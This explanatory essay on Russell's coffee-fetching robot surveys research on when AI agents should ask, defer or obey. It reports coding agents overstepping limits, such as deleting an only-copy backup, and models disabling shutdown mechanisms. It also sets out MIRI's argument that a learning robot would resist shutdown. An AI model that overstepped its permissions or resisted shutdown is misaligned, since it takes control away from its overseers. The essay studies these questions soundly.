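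Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks with a simulated user, found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, while the burden on the user grew. It also found that a good question has to be one the user can answer. Harriet can tell Robbie whether €13 is too much, but she may have no idea which coffee machine the café should use.

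Pu and colleagues also varied how much the user would mind being interrupted, as Russell suggests. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 trials, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Access to the waiting user raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points, compared with 16.7 for the executive. The model asked fewer questions when interruptions were less welcome, and its score rose more per question, as the theory recommends. However, the researchers had told it fairly directly what to do, whereas Robbie would have to work out for himself how much Harriet minds.

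The request in the coffee example leaves out a limit on the price. In October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues tested a similar kind of omission in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the constraints, such as which data the agent may use. They then ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), totaling 20,160 runs.

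In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in about 9% to 11% of the runs with unclear or missing information, and in the fourth they asked in 27%. When the goal was missing, agents completed only 14% of tasks, so the failure was at least visible. When the constraints were missing, they completed 77.5%, about as many as with full instructions, but kept to the intended constraints in only 4.7% of runs. No run both completed the task and kept to the constraints, so the agents that finished were like a robot that buys a €22 coffee and reports success.

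Blaming all of this on poor judgment would be unfair, because an agent can't obey a rule it has no way of knowing. With the constraints written out, the same agents complied in almost 99% of runs. But the agents could have asked when they lacked information, and they seldom did. Nobody answered questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting the results of runs with full instructions. By that estimate, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the constraints were missing.

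Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't make it ask well. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that prompted models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. The paper's training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which is close to the value of the information gained. It also rewards the model for recognising which requests are ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask relevant questions and cover more of the missing information, and it solved more tasks as a result. The improvement carried over between programming and database work, which suggests that the model had learned something general about when it needs help.

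### Steps nobody approved

The reasoning of the off-switch game implies that an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage, because a question can then prevent larger losses. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action and the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or one that other people relied on. The agents did not need approval for individual steps.

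Higher stakes made almost no difference, with agents acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. The clarity of the target mattered far more. When agents acted, 68% of runs were safe if the instruction named the target exactly, but only 9% were safe with the vaguest descriptions. Across the five combinations of model and software, agents hit a wrong target or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted. They ended between 1.7% and 44.5% of all runs with a clarifying question.

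Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target prompts a question because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. Danger alone doesn't point to a specific missing fact. An agent that weighed its possible losses as Robbie does would have a reason to ask in both cases. The study used mostly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones may do better.

Agents can also overstep when the instruction is clear enough to follow safely. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a request to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and an old backup file with the only copy of a company's database password. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the backup, but three of the four products they tried deleted both.

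Across about 7,500 runs on harmless tasks, agents took unapproved actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three products that let them proceed freely, and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, found such behaviour in about 20% of tasks, but it searches for situations likely to provoke it, so the figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use.

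Stating the limits made a large difference here too. On matched tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it had permission to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. The surrounding software also mattered, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 taking unapproved actions in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. A developer can therefore prevent many of these errors by making the agent stop and ask, even if the model wouldn't do so unprompted.

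## Whether an order is more than evidence

Robbie fetches Harriet's coffee because her order is good evidence that she wants it. If he had stronger evidence that she would be happier without it, the same reasoning would lead him to disobey. Whether that is a flaw depends on how often he would be right, and on whether Harriet is entitled to her coffee even when he is right.

### When the robot thinks it knows better

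In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Russell and two colleagues studied what a robot can gain by disobeying. In their model, a person gives a series of orders, and after each one the robot chooses whether to carry it out or do something else. The robot gains nothing by disobeying if she always orders what is best for her, but if she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can do better than one that carries out every order literally. Suppose Harriet has asked for decaf every evening for a year and one evening asks for an espresso. Robbie might treat the request as a mistake and bring decaf. Over many such evenings, this might serve her better than always obeying.

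The gain depends on how well the robot understands the person. Milli and colleagues found that the robot did worse when it was wrong about which things the person cared about or how reliable she was. For instance, Robbie may not know that Harriet has to drive through the night. The researchers also looked for ways a robot could detect such errors, and concluded that robots should use judgement about when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

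A robot can have a reason to disobey even when the person rarely makes mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, changes the hotel example so that Robbie considers every value from −10 to +90 equally likely. Booking at once is then worth +40. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = +40.5 if Harriet's answer always reflects what she wants. But Robbie may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking and then obeying is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the value of booking at once when ε exceeds about 1.2%. This limit is far lower than in the original example, where Robbie was much less sure that Harriet would like the hotel.

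Suppose the error rate is 2% and Harriet says no. Robbie now thinks there is an 84% chance that she dislikes the hotel. By his own estimate, he would still do better to book it, because he expects to lose 5 if she dislikes it and gain 45 if she likes it, for an average gain of nearly 3. The theorem about the value of information gives him a reason to listen to her, but not to do as she says. As Neth points out, deferring means giving up the option of hearing her answer and ignoring it.

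Even the reason to listen depends on strong assumptions. The theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Applying the rule exactly is, in general, more computation than any machine can manage, so a real robot would have to approximate it. A robot that doubts its own updating can sometimes do better by refusing free information. One designed to give extra weight to the worst case may also avoid information, because the information might mislead it.

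Neth accepts that Robbie is right to overrule an answer he has good reason to think mistaken, if Robbie's prior is reasonable. But Russell made the robot uncertain so that nobody would have to write down the correct objective, and a correct prior over people's preferences may be just as hard to write. Relying on Robbie's judgment is also less reassuring when he can't undo his action. With coffee, Harriet misses only one cup if Robbie obeys a mistaken "no", so he can follow the advice to err towards obedience with very little harm.

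### Confident and wrong

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that as Robbie learns more about Harriet, he will eventually become certain of her true preferences, as long as his prior gave them some probability, however small. He will then stop deferring to her, but she will never want to stop him, because he will do exactly what she would have done in his place.

The outcome is worse if Robbie's prior excludes the truth. Suppose a paperclip is worth 12 cents to Harriet and a staple 88, but Robbie is absolutely certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents. A prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so nothing Harriet does can persuade him that the value is 12. He becomes increasingly certain that it is 25, the closest value he allows. If someone then offered four paperclips for one of her staples, he would accept, believing that she had gained 25 cents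 when she had actually lost 40.

Russell's remedy is to rule out no preferences in advance. Harriet might hate staples and pay to be rid of them, so Robbie should allow for negative values. That is manageable, but she might also value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, which no single number can express, or care about things that nobody thought to list. Russell therefore wants a robot that, when it cannot explain a person's choice, infers that it has overlooked something and tries to work out what. In 2019 he knew of no working examples of such a robot.

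The €20 ceiling in the coffee calculation has the same weakness. If Harriet would gladly pay €30, Robbie can't learn this from her behaviour. When she buys a €22 cup herself, he has to treat it as a mistake.

Some critics of Russell's approach, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think a robot would eventually stop deferring even without such an oversight. MIRI published the argument as *Problem of fully updated deference*. A commentary on it, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), gives the example of a robot that can't tell whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off-switch, and the robot infers that blue was wrong. On Russell's account, it should let the programmer switch it off, because people know which of the other two is right and will pursue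 it themselves.

MIRI objects that the robot has a better option than letting people switch it off. It can stay on, learn what people want by watching or asking them, and then produce it more effectively than they could. Once it has learned everything it can, it acts like a machine with a fixed objective. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now. Designers could try to prevent this by making human behaviour uninformative to the robot, but that would also remove its reason to defer, since it deferred only because it believed that people's behaviour indicates the right answer.

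Russell replied that the robot starts with a weak prior and converges only gradually, so it would still let people switch it off for the reasons in the original off-switch analysis. He also thinks the critics undervalue what a method for learning preferences achieves. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but someone can write a procedure for finding it and prove that the procedure works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences, but answered that if the rule learns the wrong thing, people still won't be able to switch the machine off.

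Much of this disagreement depends on the robot's prior. If the prior includes Harriet's true preferences and the robot reasons well, a robot that refuses to be switched off should usually be right that switching it off would leave her worse off. If the prior doesn't include them, the robot will resist in order to pursue something she doesn't want. The argument also depends on the machine being able to learn nearly everything relevant about a person, but Robbie, at a coffee counter, doesn't even know whether Harriet has changed her mind since he left.

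### Orders as authority

If Robbie disobeyed Harriet and turned out to be right about what she would enjoy, she might still object that the decision was hers. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an account of orders that helps explain this complaint.

Evidence adds weight to one side of a decision, and stronger evidence on the other side can outweigh it. Raz thought an authoritative order works differently. As Craig explains in *Raz and His Critics*, such an order gives its recipient a "protected reason", which combines a reason to do as ordered with an "exclusionary reason". An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on some considerations that would otherwise count. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer 2023) quotes Raz's view that these reasons are also crucial to understanding promises and decisions.

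Suppose a manager tells an assistant to buy the office coffee from the café downstairs, and the assistant thinks the one across the road is slightly better. If the instruction is evidence, the assistant weighs it with what he knows about the two cafés and goes to whichever seems better. If it is an order in Raz's sense, he stops comparing the coffee. He may still take account of a fire downstairs, because the order excludes only some considerations.

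Not everyone who gives orders has this authority. Raz's main test, as Placani describes it in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, is whether people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives. Those people must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate.

Raz was writing about people, but his test can also be applied to Robbie. On Russell's principles, all the reasons that apply to Robbie come from human preferences. If only Harriet's preferences are at stake, her orders have authority over him as long as he serves those preferences better by following her orders than by trusting his own judgement. This is close to the condition for deferring in the off-switch game, and it means that her authority shrinks as he learns more about her preferences.

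The two views still differ on whether Robbie should weigh every order against his own estimate of what she wants. On Russell's view he should, so an error in that estimate can affect how he responds to any order. On Raz's view he sets the estimate aside wherever her authority applies, which would reduce the damage from a bad prior but also lead him to carry out more of her mistaken orders.

Harriet's words may not be an order. Owens, in *What is the Problem with Authority*, observes that someone who does what a friend asks lets the friend make the decision, even though the friend has given no command. "Fetch me a cup of coffee!" has the grammar of a command, and Russell calls it one, but between friends it would be a request. Either way, the speaker expects the listener to accept her choice of drink. If Robbie privately decides that tea would suit Harriet better and brings that instead, he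 has taken that choice from her.

Raz's account doesn't require Robbie to make the desert trek either. Harriet's order may exclude his opinions about caffeine, but it gives him no reason to keep quiet about the two-hundred-mile distance, which she needs to know to decide sensibly. Raz and Russell differ over the robot that has all the facts and disagrees with her.

Russell could answer that Harriet also prefers to have her own way. Robbie would then count her annoyance at being overruled as a reason to obey. This would make him more obedient, but a large enough benefit from overruling her would still outweigh her wish to decide.

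### Machines built to defer

Some researchers would make deference the machine's purpose, so that it no longer depends on the machine's uncertainty. Max Harms of MIRI described one such plan in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He would train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other goals or values. By corrigible he means that the people in charge stay informed and can intervene and correct the AI's mistakes, even as it becomes more powerful than they are. He thinks earlier attempts failed because they added corrigibility to some other goal, such as making the world good, which gave the AI a reason to resist being stopped.

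Harms distinguishes corrigibility from literal obedience with the example of the enchanted brooms in *Fantasia*, which keep fetching water while Mickey Mouse shouts at them to stop. The desert robot would also fail his definition, even though it does exactly what Harriet said, because for ten days she doesn't know what it is doing and can't call it back. A corrigible robot would report the problem, as Russell recommends, but it would do so to keep her in control, not to satisfy her preferences.

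One risk of the plan is that an AI that learns to like being switched off may switch itself off at once, or frighten people into doing it. Harms also imagines an AI that cares 99% about corrigibility and 1% about paperclips, and says nobody knows which goal would end up controlling its behavior. He hopes people could correct the remaining faults in an AI that is nearly corrigible, as long as it is not yet too capable. Even so, he calls the project "extremely dangerous" and would rather companies slowed down. The idea had led to essentially no experiments by the time of the interview.

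*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving absolute priority to one instruction, the order to shut down. It cites tests in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A large bonus for obeying isn't enough to prevent this. If stopping when told is worth 100 points and each errand 10, a robot with eleven errands left has a reason to keep going. A larger bonus only increases the number of errands needed to outweigh it.

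Their solution is a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers errands only to break ties. No number of cups of coffee can then outweigh an order to stop. This resembles Raz's idea of an order that displaces other reasons.

The same method works badly for vaguer rules. If "do not kill" has absolute priority, a robot may refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because every drive carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. That distinction seems sensible, since a designer can make "stop" binding because it needs little interpretation, while a robot ordered to fetch coffee still has to work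 out what Harriet had in mind.

### When there is no preference to discover

Russell's account assumes that Harriet's order reveals a preference she already has, but she might not have one. Suppose she wants to be alert this afternoon, which favors coffee, and to sleep well tonight, which favors tea, and she has no settled way of weighing one against the other. Economists call such preferences incomplete because they don't rank every pair of options.

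If somebody makes Harriet choose anyway, Benavoli and colleagues suggest that she combines the two concerns using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. If coffee scores 8 points for alertness and 2 for sleep, and tea scores 3 and 6, she chooses coffee whenever alertness gets more than four-ninths of the weight. If the weight on alertness averages one half and typically varies by about a tenth, she will choose coffee about 71% of the time.

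A robot that assumes she has a single ranking will conclude that she slightly prefers coffee and often makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes a perfectly rational person look unreliable. A robot that doesn't represent its own uncertainty will then never choose to defer to her. They make the same criticism of the usual way of training language models, in which people must pick the better of two answers and can't say that neither is better.

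One proposal is to let people say that they can't rank two options, and to have the robot keep a separate score for each concern. The robot can then recommend one option over another when it is better on every score. Judged this way, deferring to Harriet is never worse than acting alone if she is rational. But when the scores conflict, the robot can't decide between the options, so it may consult her more often and be less useful.

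Harriet can usually tell whether she wants coffee, so most of her orders are just reports of a preference. When she has no settled preference, her order is more than a report, because she decides the question by giving it. Robbie could not have predicted her decision by studying her more closely. He has a reason to respect it even if she doesn't know her own mind better than he does.

### Understanding the sentence

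Language models can already work out that someone who asks for coffee doesn't want a ten-day trek. The forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* uses this kind of understanding to question Russell's other coffee story, about the robot that disables its off-switch. Russell had said in an online debate that it was trivial to construct a simple decision problem in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would disable a human who might switch it off. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would give it such a "moronic" objective.

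The post distinguishes two machines that "fetch the coffee" might bring to mind. One is the "Javan Roomba", a cup-holder on wheels whose programmers have built in everything it needs to know about coffee. It can't find a sinister way to succeed because it can do so little. The other is the "Promethean Servant", which receives an English sentence it was not specifically trained on. It has to work out whose coffee the speaker means, how much to bring, whether it may freeze the coffee to avoid spills, and whether downloading a picture of a cup would count.

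The post argues that a machine that gets all of this right would be unlikely to conclude that killing someone on the way is acceptable. Its general understanding would provide at least some safeguards without anyone having to add them separately. It would also have to be uncertain about what the speaker meant, as Russell wants.

People who replied to the post objected that the Servant's real objective is to satisfy requests, and that its designers may have specified this badly. It might fetch coffee perfectly while secretly breeding creatures whose requests are easy to satisfy. Harms similarly argues that a machine could know exactly what its makers intended and not care, just as people know that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction and use birth control anyway.

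The post is right that a bare coffee objective is a poor model of how today's assistants handle a sentence. But the agents that finished their tasks without asking about missing limits show that understanding an order doesn't ensure good conduct. Designers still have to decide what a model should do with its interpretation.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its AI models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. It also ranks instructions by who gives them, putting its own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It compares a business that deploys Claude to an employer, whose reasonable instructions an employee will generally follow without being given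 reasons. Claude may refuse unethical instructions and voice disagreement, but Anthropic asks it not to undermine legitimate human efforts to stop or correct it.

Both companies therefore combine the approaches. They want a model to interpret a request for coffee much as Russell would have Robbie interpret it, but they also give some instructions authority because of who issued them. If a café tells its ordering assistant not to sell coffee after closing time, a customer's clear desire for coffee doesn't justify an exception.
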